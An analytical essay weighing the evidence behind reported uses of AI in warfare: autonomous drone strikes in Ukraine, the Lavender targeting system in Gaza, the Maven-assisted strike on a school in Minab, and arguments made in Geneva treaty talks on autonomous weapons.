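On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type that looks like a model aeroplane.

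The main account is Andrew Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), based on information from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Kramer reports that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, its software reportedly chose the exact aim point, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. Before reaching the station, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

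The table lists the physical evidence. Some of the alternative explanations are based on what is known about similar drones, and others are only possibilities that an investigator would need to rule out.

| Finding | What Ukrainian investigators inferred | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to image recognition | The drone made its own targeting decisions | The computer handled navigation, or kept the drone on a target that a person had chosen |
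| No antenna for a control link | No operator could steer the drone or see through its camera | The drone flew to preset coordinates, an operator steered it through a fibre-optic cable, or the explosion destroyed the antenna |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was flying them | The same coordinates or cable, or monitoring equipment that missed a brief signal |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone followed landmarks to stay on course | This is probably correct, but it concerns navigation and not the choice of target |
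| Code listing types of object to attack | The drone recognised and selected the propane tanks | The software refined the aim at a target already chosen, or the function was present but switched off |

Intact drones from the same series help exclude some of these alternatives. *NYT* (2026), an article by the independent Russian news site Meduza, reports that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. An explosion cannot have removed the antenna from a drone that did not explode. A fibre-optic drone unwinds its cable from a spool, which investigators would probably have noticed. But neither point rules out a drone that used its camera to navigate to fixed coordinates. Russia has good reason to build such a drone because Ukrainian jamming often disrupts satellite navigation.

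*Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, in International Business Times, reports that Ukrainian intelligence had already offered that explanation for the terrain images on another Russian drone, the V2U. The V2U carries the same Nvidia computer but also has a wireless adapter, so the computer alone does not show that a drone has no radio link. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found another Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. Nvidia told Kramer that it sells the product to students, developers and start-ups. The company does not sell it in Russia, but resellers make it widely available.

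Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the Nvidia module "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. If officials have described the code correctly, it is surely better proof, because a drone that only had to reach a set of coordinates would not need a list of objects to attack. The other four findings fit a navigation system about as well as they fit autonomous targeting.

The officials said they could read the code because the module had no encryption. It is less clear which drone the code came from. Kramer refers to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while Tom's Hardware mentions modules from both this attack and intact test drones. The Insider writes that experts had found the computers in other Russian drones. If investigators read the code only on an intact drone, their conclusion about the fatal one assumes that both ran the same software. That is plausible,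 but software is likely to vary between drones in a test programme.

Kramer and his colleagues saw debris from two Russian drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the photographs. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The photographs also do not reveal the computers' software, so readers depend on Ukrainian officials for the more important claim about the code.

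Many outlets repeated the story within a day, including Semafor, where Ruberry (2026) wrote of deaths without a human in the loop in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. These reports rely on Kramer's and should not count as further corroboration. The Ukrainian officials are a party to the war and have an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons. But Ukraine also tests similar systems, as its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, acknowledged to the New York Times. Meduza places the tests in Russian-occupied Crimea. A government that wanted only to condemn such weapons would have had good reason to keep its own tests secret.

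There is good evidence that Russia has been testing drones that recognise objects and attack them, and the Molniya of 6 July was fairly likely one of them. It is much less certain that the drone had selected a propane tank on that flight, because it hit the wall first. Unless investigators recovered a record of the flight, they have inferred the choice of tank from what the software was designed to do.

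### Who was in control on 6 July

Bubynets died because the drone flew into a building, not because the software mistook her for a propane tank. A drone flying the same path to fixed coordinates would have hit the same wall. A pilot with a working video link might have flown over the building or turned away on seeing people below, although pilots crash drones too. The drone's autonomy may therefore have contributed to the deaths mainly because it left no pilot to correct the drone's course.

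People had also chosen to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia had targeted pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. A perfectly accurate drone would have blown up a fuel tank near an apartment building and might have killed more people. Better supervision would not have prevented this if the supervisor had wanted that result.

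On this evidence, the strike lacked human control by design, like the launch of a Harpy without a link to its operators. If the drone had no antenna, its builders had left out any means of supervising it after launch. The strike would be a control failure only if the Russians had relied on a safeguard that did not work, and nobody has reported one.

Whether the drone was autonomous is open to argument. An American official could call it semi-autonomous, on the grounds that the operators had selected the target, a particular petrol station, and the software only chose where to hit it. By the ICRC's definition, it was autonomous if its own sensors triggered the attack. Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, quotes newer wording from the chair of the Geneva treaty talks, which covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Whether the drone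 fits that wording depends largely on whether the target was the station or the tank. The phrase "Guided entirely by AI" in the headline of Kramer's article leaves out the people who chose the station.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, made a more far-reaching claim in a New Scientist story published on 10 June 2026, a few weeks before the Zaporizhzhia strike. He told the magazine that ten drones had attacked Russian positions about two years earlier with no human involved in choosing the targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the attack near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024.

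dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* describes how the test supposedly worked. The quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets within a set radius. From then on there was no connection and no video feed, according to Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. An earlier item in Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the instruction as destroying everything the drones encountered.

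Because nobody could watch the attack, the Ukrainians sent piloted drones afterwards to inspect the area. Kokhanovskyy gave the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026). The published accounts mention no other corroboration, and the report of this inspection also comes from Kokhanovskyy. Even footage of the bodies would not by itself show which weapon killed the soldiers, because artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers near Chasiv Yar. Images of the same ground shortly before the attack, and drone fragments beside the truck and the bodies, would help connect the deaths to the ten drones.

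Kokhanovskyy may well have direct knowledge, since he develops drones and, according to dev.ua, co-owns a drone company called Aero Center. But he also benefits, commercially and otherwise, from a story about a successful autonomous attack. He spoke at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that need people only at the last step. His account is a little more credible because the result he described was modest, two soldiers and a truck for ten drones.

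Ukraine has not confirmed the attack. Its rules bar fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, but this is weak evidence against the attack, given what Fedorov has since said about tests in Crimea. Those tests make it more plausible that Ukraine would try such an attack, but they do not confirm that it did so in 2024.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the lack of control was again deliberate. Somebody chose the mode, the distance and the search area, and launched the drones knowing that nobody could recall them. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* similarly describes people in both Ukrainian cases as giving up parts of the targeting process to machines. If a drone set to attack everything it finds kills a medic or a prisoner, it has done what it was set to do, and the fault lies mostly with whoever chose that setting and the search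 area.

If Ukraine's ban was already in force in 2024 and the unit ignored it, commanders had lost control of their soldiers or suppliers. The published accounts describe the rules as they stand in 2026 and do not name anyone who authorised the test, so the Ukrainian authorities would have to clarify whether this happened.

### Distinguishing target selection from terminal guidance

Both sides in Ukraine use AI widely for what Kramer calls the "last mile". A pilot picks out a vehicle on the video feed and locks on to it, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way even if jamming cuts the link. With autonomous selection, the operator supplies an area and a type of object, and the software finds one. Both kinds of drone need a camera and a computer that can follow an object, so their wreckage can look much the same. An investigator has to establish whether a person chose the object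 before the software locked on to it.

The mission settings may help distinguish terminal guidance from an autonomous search. A file for terminal guidance might contain an image of one building or the position of one vehicle, and the operator's command to attack it. A file for an autonomous search would probably contain a boundary, a list of object types and perhaps a minimum confidence score. The Zaporizhzhia settings may have included elements of both, with the position of a petrol station and an instruction to look for tanks.

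A drone's settings show only what somebody planned, so an investigator would use its log to establish what happened, comparing the time of the operator's last command with the time the software locked on. If the operator approved the target after the lock, a person was in the loop. No one was in the loop if the link had already been down for five minutes when the software first found anything. A log from 6 July could also show whether the drone had picked out a tank before it hit the wall.

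With the software in hand, engineers can do more than read a list of targets. They can check whether the program attacks as soon as it recognises an object or waits for approval. They can also run the recovered computer on simulated video of a petrol station and then move the tanks in the video. A drone that recognises tanks would follow them, while one that flies to coordinates would still aim at the old spot. Putting several tanks in view would show whether the drone chooses among them without help. Ukraine could let foreign experts repeat such tests on an intact module, which would support its account better than more photographs of the hardware.

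Where no software survives, the pattern of many strikes may help investigators work out whether the drones had an operator, but a single crash short of the target is almost useless. For example, if drones hit the propane tanks at ten petrol stations with different layouts, even where staff had recently moved the tanks, preset coordinates would be hard to accept as the explanation. Pilots could also hit those tanks, so investigators would still need to rule out a radio or cable link.

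None of these methods shows whether the operators had been relying on a link that then failed. To establish that, an investigator needs the operators' orders, control station or testimony, which the other side seldom has in wartime.

Gerald Mako, who wrote the August article in Small Wars Journal, warns that autonomous drones may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which would make unlawful attacks easier to deny. This is true on the attacker's side, where nobody is watching a screen. But the Zaporizhzhia investigation suggests that the wreckage of an autonomous drone can hold more evidence of the decision to attack than that of a piloted one, because an autonomous drone has to carry its targeting instructions, while a pilot may make the decision many kilometres away. Investigators could read these instructions because the Russians had not encrypted them, which would be easy to change.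 The Kargu-2 is harder to assess because it can operate with a pilot or autonomously. Even an intact one from Libya would show only what it could do, not which mode it had used, unless the log of its last flight had survived.

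## Testimony, leaks and fact-finding on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israeli officers have described using Lavender in Gaza, and US commanders used the Maven Smart System to prepare strikes on Iran in 2026. Both are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, but their use still bears on whether human approval is a real check. Approval works only if the person giving it has a chance of spotting a mistake and is free to refuse. If an officer approves names without looking at the evidence, a teacher the software has mistaken for a fighter is in about as much danger as if no human were involved.

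Neither the Israeli nor the US military has published records of how its officers reviewed targets, so most of the evidence about those reviews comes from insiders who spoke anonymously. In Iran, investigators outside the US military could also use satellite images, video and missile fragments to examine the site of a strike and compare their findings with the insiders' accounts.

### What six Israeli officers described

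On 3 April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

According to the officers, Lavender learned the traits of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for similar traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Commanders chose the score above which someone counted as a suspected militant, and in the first weeks of the war the list reached as many as 37,000 names. Its length depended on the threshold commanders chose as well as on the size of the armed groups.

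About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, dealt with dozens a day and felt that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. These checks were mainly meant to confirm that the target was a man.

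At 20 seconds a name, approval takes so little work that one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and ten people could finish in under three working days. The officers did not claim that anyone had reviewed the whole list this way.

The check would also have missed most mistakes. The armed groups' fighters are men, so a woman on the list was almost certainly an error, but a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass. If a list of 1,000 names contained 100 errors, 25 of them women, the check would remove the 25 women and leave 75 innocent men among 975 names, raising the list's accuracy from 90 per cent to about 92. The officers said that the list could include relatives of militants, people who had acquired a militant's old phone, and police and civil-defence workers whose communications resembled those of fighters.

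The reported error rate of 10 per cent is the share of sampled names that the checkers judged wrong, at whatever threshold was in force when they took the sample. One officer said that the training data had labelled civil-defence workers as Hamas operatives, so the army's definition of a correct identification may have been too broad. The rate also does not measure the share of strikes that killed the wrong person, because not everyone on the list was attacked.

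It also leaves out civilians who died beside a correctly identified target. The officers said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 for a senior commander. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted them when a marked man entered his family home, where it was easier to strike him. Careful supervision of Lavender would not have prevented those deaths, because commanders had accepted them in advance. The control failure the officers described concerns only the people whom the software wrongly marked and whom a human reviewer was supposed to notice.

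### The Israeli denial and later evidence

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said the database did not produce a list of permissible targets. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and military directives.

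Part of this denial depends on definitions, because a tool that combines many sources and gives each person a score could be called either a database or a prediction system. The military's description does not rule out such a score. The statement about independent examination contradicts the officers' accounts more directly, but it describes a rule rather than what officers did in practice. Both could be true if officers completed the required examination in 20 seconds.

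Some evidence against the denial comes from inside the military. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups from their resemblance to known ones. He was describing the fighting of 2021, and he said that intelligence officers still made the decisions. The lecture supports the claim that the military had a tool like Lavender before the war, but it does not show how carefully anyone checked the tool's output in October 2023.

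Human Rights Watch, a campaign and research organisation, assessed Lavender and three other Israeli digital tools in a question-and-answer document in September 2024. It concluded that the tools appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them could breach the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions before an attack. Among its technical criticisms was that Lavender appeared to learn from a set of known militants and a much larger set of unclassified people. Software trained this way has few confirmed civilians to learn from, which makes it hard to tell how often it will mistake a civilian for a fighter. Human Rights Watch had no access to the software and relied partly on the +972 investigation, so its assessment is useful as an analysis of the reported design but only weakly corroborates that officers used the software as reported.

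The Guardian also published the six officers' accounts on 3 April 2024, but Abraham had shared them with the newspaper, so it was not a second source. In December 2024, The New York Times reported, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack. The limit of 20 is close to the figure the six officers had given for junior militants, which makes them more credible on other subjects. The 20-second review and the 10 per cent error rate still rest mainly on the officers' word.

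### How far to trust an anonymous insider

Anonymous testimony is often the only way to learn how officers review targets, because a named officer could face prison for describing the process. But anonymous witnesses risk less if they exaggerate, and readers can't judge whether they were in a position to know. A reporter who knows their names can check what positions they held and compare their stories, but readers have to trust that the reporter did so.

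The Lavender testimony is fairly strong compared with the evidence for other cases. It comes from six first-hand witnesses, while the UN Panel's claim about the Kargu-2 in Libya may rest on a single confidential source. Several of the officers were describing their own conduct, some of it discreditable, whereas the Ukrainian developer who told New Scientist about his autonomous drones had a product to promote. However, people who agree to talk to a critical magazine may be unhappier with the army than their colleagues, and six officers cannot know what every targeting unit did.

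Some of the claims are also easier to remember accurately than others. Crew members aboard the Vincennes misremembered an airliner's height during a few frightening minutes. A man who has approved dozens of targets a day for weeks is less likely to be wrong about the routine, though the 20 seconds he recalls may have been 15 or 40. The error rate comes from an internal check that few of the witnesses are likely to have carried out. They may have heard the result from someone else, and a rounded figure like 90 per cent can easily lose its qualifications as people repeat it.

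News reports based on leaks can look like independent confirmation when they share a source. If two newspapers quote unnamed officials who read the same internal memo, both will repeat any error in it. This is a bigger problem in the Minab case, where at least four news organisations have cited unnamed people in reports on the inquiry or the decision-making, and some may have spoken to the same people.

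### Two missiles at a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that was once part of the same compound.

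The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, three experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, published its findings on 17 September. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026), from the small activist outlet YAC News, summarizes them in detail. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor. Soon after, another struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, and Bellingcat, which investigates using publicly available material, identified where a video of a missile diving into the compound was filmed.

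The mission found that the school was "the intended point of impact", ruling out a stray missile aimed at the base. Two direct hits on the middle of one building are hard to explain as a navigation error. An investigator would need to establish why the school was on the target list.

### From the database to the launch

US intelligence had recorded the site as a military compound years earlier, probably correctly. Straight Arrow News, a US news site, reports that 2013 satellite images show the school and the base in one compound, and 2016 images show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* says the walls and entrances were completed in 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The military's record stayed the same,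 and ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), retelling a New York Times story, reports that Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, produced the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. Anyone who built a target list from that database would not have seen the note. The United States therefore had part of the correct information for more than six years. Similarly, part of the correct information was available somewhere in the carrier group when the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets.

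The people who approved the strikes may also have been able to see warnings about old records. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian target records as outdated and due for review. Three people familiar with the decisions told the network that senior commanders had approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" and that this had contributed directly to the strike on the school. Straight Arrow News, in its account of CNN's story, identified the databases as the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and its intended replacement, an AI-powered system called MARS.

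Its opening sentences go further, claiming that commanders disregarded warnings about this particular site. The details lower down support the weaker claim that some records carried warnings and that overriding such warnings led to the strike. A warning on the Minab record would be much more damaging than a general warning that many Iranian records were old, because a commander could have responded to it by ordering one analyst to look at one recent image.

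The fullest account of what happened next comes from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously in the Los Angeles Times article. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* credits the reporting to Bloomberg. The officials said the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That left less time to finalise the target list. According to the officials, staff entered the Minab site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

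By then Maven did much more than search drone footage. The software company Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data sources and lets commanders use them to plan and co-ordinate operations. It sits between the raw intelligence and the later stages of review. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Some Centcom staff also expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials called this an over-reliance on AI, and it is unclear where the expectation came from.

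A proposed target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and the crews who launch the weapon. More reviewers help only if they use different evidence. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard will check whether it is legal to attack a Revolutionary Guard building, and a missile crew will check the coordinates against the order. If nobody opens a recent image, six reviews may catch no more errors than one would.

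The review most likely to bring in different evidence, by the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, did not take place. These teams map the civilians around a target, estimate how many are likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration expanded them after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Hegseth then dismantled most of them, cutting around 90 per cent of their roughly 200 staff, according to ProPublica figures cited by Straight Arrow News. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, though Centcom later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign.

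No one from a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and to a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine in recent years. The officials were unsure whether one would have raised doubts about the site. It might have, since a map of civilian buildings near a naval base should include a primary school with a football pitch. But a single adviser could hardly have examined more than 1,000 targets before the first day, so restoring the reviews without the staff would probably have achieved little.

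CNN's sources say that senior commanders gave the final approval to attack. The quality of that decision depends on what the commanders saw. They may have lacked information because they saw only a label and a set of coordinates, or they may have seen that the record was overdue for review and gone ahead to save time, even though they had the means to stop the strike.

### What each investigator had access to

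| Account | Access | Explanation of the strike | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials describing the Pentagon inquiry | Direct involvement in the inquiry | Outdated intelligence, rushed planning, over-reliance on Maven, no civilian-harm review | They are unnamed, and the inquiry's report is unpublished |
| CNN's sources | Familiarity with the decisions | Commanders approved strikes despite warnings about old records | They are unnamed, and it is unclear whether the Minab record carried a warning |
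| UN fact-finding mission | Interviews, satellite images, video, photographs, munitions analysis, Iranian official statements | The US aimed at the school without verifying that it was a military target | It could not inspect US targeting records |
| Amnesty International | Evidence from outside the US military | The US failed to take all feasible precautions | It left open whether AI had played a role |
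| Palantir | Its own software and contracts | There is no evidence that the software was at fault | It has a commercial and legal interest |
| Former officers | Experience of how targeting works | People, not AI, were to blame | Experience of earlier operations does not reveal what happened in this one |

The Pentagon inquiry had the best access. It began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The officials who described the inquiry to reporters were limited in what they could share, and they may have had their own reasons for talking. An officer who dislikes the cuts to civilian-harm teams has a motive to stress them, and one who wants to protect colleagues may prefer to focus on software. The account is more believable because it spreads the blame across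 intelligence staff, planners, political leaders and users of Maven.

The UN mission's evidence is stronger on the attack than on the planning. The mission interviewed 73 people, but for its whole report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters. Satellite images can show a playground and fragments can identify a missile, but neither shows what a database in Florida or Washington contained. The mission therefore probably relied on press reports of the American inquiry when it concluded that the US had failed to update its targeting databases. If so, its agreement with the unnamed officials is less independent than it looks.

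Human Rights Watch depended on the same leaks. Its first statement, *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026), published on 7 March, asked both the United States and Israel to establish whether they were responsible. Five days later, after the New York Times had reported the preliminary American findings, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the findings showed a violation of the laws of war, not "a blameless mistake". This is a legal judgement about the reported facts and adds no new evidence for them.

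None of these accounts seriously disputes that the US hit the school, and those that discuss the intelligence agree that it was out of date. They differ on how much the people involved knew. The officials described small errors and missed opportunities that added up. The UN mission went further and found that the US had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (The Business Times, *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). On that basis, it saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

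Outsiders will struggle to prove recklessness because it depends on a person's state of mind. CNN's report about the warnings is the best support for the mission's view. If commanders knew that the records were old and attacked without checking them, they accepted a risk of hitting something else. If the warnings never reached them, the failure looks more like negligence by the organisation that kept the records.

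The US government rejected the mission's findings without answering them in detail. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes the State Department as giving them no credibility because the Human Rights Council was biased and the US had withdrawn from it. President Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible for the attack on the school. In June, citing an investigation, he said that "nobody" had attacked it on purpose, and in July he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

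ARY News wrongly reported in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility. The preliminary finding had leaked, but the government had not endorsed it. The nearest thing to an official admission came in May, when Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, testified to the House of Representatives and linked the damage to an American attack. He also promised transparency. The officials said in September that the investigation had been almost complete for several months, but the Pentagon called it ongoing. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), an EFE news agency report dated 27 November, states that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions. Relatives of the dead had begun a civil case in Tehran that week, seeking compensation from the United States.

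### Why the death tolls differ

Early death tolls for the strike on the Iranian girls' school were higher than later ones. In March, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited a reported toll of 168 in a statement from his office, OHCHR. Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* (2026) gave at least 175. Iran's Foreign Ministry claimed that the dead included more than 170 pupils.

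Some of the difference between the reported death tolls seems to come from confusion over who was counted. Gulf News cites Iranian state media for a total of 168 dead, most of them children. Straight Arrow News cites the same media for at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or at least 182 people. Since 168 appears in both reports, a total for everyone was probably mistaken for a total for children, or the reverse.

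Several later accounts put the death toll in Minab at 156. Amnesty's count includes 120 children. ABC Color's breakdown of 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic adds up to the same total. The UN mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two attacks, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, three more than Amnesty counted. The reason for the difference is unclear.

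This agreement is encouraging, but the figures may all come from one Iranian list. The Business Times attributes its figure of around 120 schoolchildren to Iranian officials, and foreign investigators would have struggled to check death records in Minab during a war. Many reports described a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 dead pupils in ABC Color's breakdown were boys. These differences do not affect the explanation of the strike, but an account that gives a more precise toll than its sources allow may be careless about other things.

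### Was over-reliance on Maven a cause?

Palantir told reporters that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it. If staff believed that Maven would catch an outdated record and Palantir had never promised that it would, each side was relying on the other to check.

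After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said that the function had already found some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was technically possible before the war, and that the staff who expected one were wrong about the product but reasonable about what software can do. It does not prove that the earlier software was defective. The Vincennes inquiry similarly recommended changing the Aegis displays even though it found that the system had worked as designed.

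The former officers who blame people rather than AI make a good case about how the error began. The record had been wrong for about a decade, and an analyst working from the same database on paper would have seen the same military label. People also decided to attack more than 1,000 targets in a day, to cut the civilian-harm teams and to accept old records. But relying on Maven was a human decision too, so blaming people does not excuse how they used it. Staff who spent hours on a target list might have opened an image of the school out of curiosity or diligence, but they were less likely to do so when the list took minutes to prepare.

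Over-reliance would count as automation bias if staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound. The two leaked accounts appear to conflict on this point. In the officials' version, Centcom staff expected the software to flag stale intelligence, and it evidently did not. In CNN's version, the targeting systems did contain such flags, and commanders overrode them. A commander who overrides a warning to save time is not relying too much on the software. Both accounts could be true if the flags were in MIDB or MARS but did not appear in Maven, or if junior staff relied on the software while their superiors knew about the old records, though these explanations call for different remedies.

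The outdated record is well supported as a cause of the strike. It appears in every leaked account of the inquiry, satellite images show what the database had missed, and it explains why two accurate missiles hit a school. The officials' evidence makes the compressed planning and the missing civilian-harm review credible contributing factors. The claim that over-reliance on Maven contributed is less well supported. It remains an allegation, though a serious one from people with direct knowledge of the inquiry. To establish it, the inquiry would have to identify someone who did not check the Minab record because Maven had not flagged a problem. The Pentagon may already have that evidence in its interviews, or in any log of who opened the record and what the screen displayed.

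## What humanitarian organisations and governments submit as evidence

The organisations and governments that argue over a treaty on autonomous weapons have met in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Papers and statements from 2026 on both sides of the treaty debate consist mostly of legal argument and prediction. Unlike the investigators of the Minab strike, who started from a wrecked school and worked back to the causes, these organisations and governments seldom start from an attack.

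### The case for binding rules

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to the draft rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence sets off, and the second would limit all others to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships.

The ICRC supports the second proposal with the hypothetical example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A tank's status does not change in this way, so a weapon that targets tanks is less likely to hit something the law protects. This is a legal argument and does not depend on a real case. The proposal helps less with mistaken identity, the main problem in the air-defence accidents. The crew that shot down Flight 655 thought it was a fighter, and the crew that shot down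 the Tornado thought it was a missile, both of which are military objectives by nature.

The case for the proposed ban on weapons that target people depends more on prediction. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Georgia Haines, one of its legal advisers, called the risk of misidentification "incredibly high", according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). That is plausible, since a soldier may surrender just by dropping a rifle or raising a hand. But neither the paper nor Haines's quoted remarks cite a test or an attack that confirms this. The ICRC also argues by analogy with other weapons that states and armed groups have acquired and misused.

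The ICRC's short advocacy paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality" but names no incident. In November, Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on "killer robots"* reported that the UN and the ICRC had not confirmed any use of fully autonomous weapons in battle. Both statements can be true because the ICRC's definition includes air-defence guns that navies have used for decades, although most readers of the advocacy paper would probably picture newer weapons.

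In 2025 Human Rights Watch published interviews with survivors of Russian drone attacks in Kherson, in southern Ukraine. These interviews are good evidence that drones pursued civilians, but they reveal little about autonomy. WGCU notes that people were still remotely controlling the drones that Ukrainians described as "hunting" them. In its treaty work, Human Rights Watch relies mainly on legal analysis. Its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* examined whether autonomous weapons could be compatible with the rights to life, privacy and a remedy, among others. In a statement, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the Geneva experts to keep provisions on bias, predictability and traceability. After the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) cited "growing reports" that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons, but named no case.

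The Stop Killer Robots coalition (2026) argues more directly from events, telling governments at a February summit on military AI in Spain that "documented harms" in Gaza and Ukraine demanded legal safeguards. The harms are real, but not all of them are evidence for the same treaty. Israeli officers approved the names that Lavender produced, so rules confined to weapons that attack without an operator would not have covered Lavender. Other warnings from supporters of a ban are predictions. UN Geneva (2025) relayed concerns that software could mistake a wheelchair for a weapon, and that face recognition is unreliable for people with different skin tones.

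Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a British charity, comes closest to counting incidents. It has published a monitor of explosive violence for every year from 2011 to 2025, along with its methodology. It compiles its figures mainly from English-language news reports, which usually say what exploded and how many people were hurt, but seldom whether a person chose the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the same point about public information in general. AOAV's monitor could therefore show that drones are killing more civilians, but not how many of those drones had an operator. Overton's AOAV article, *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* (2026), raises the concern that armed forces are using AI more in targeting while the systems become harder to understand.

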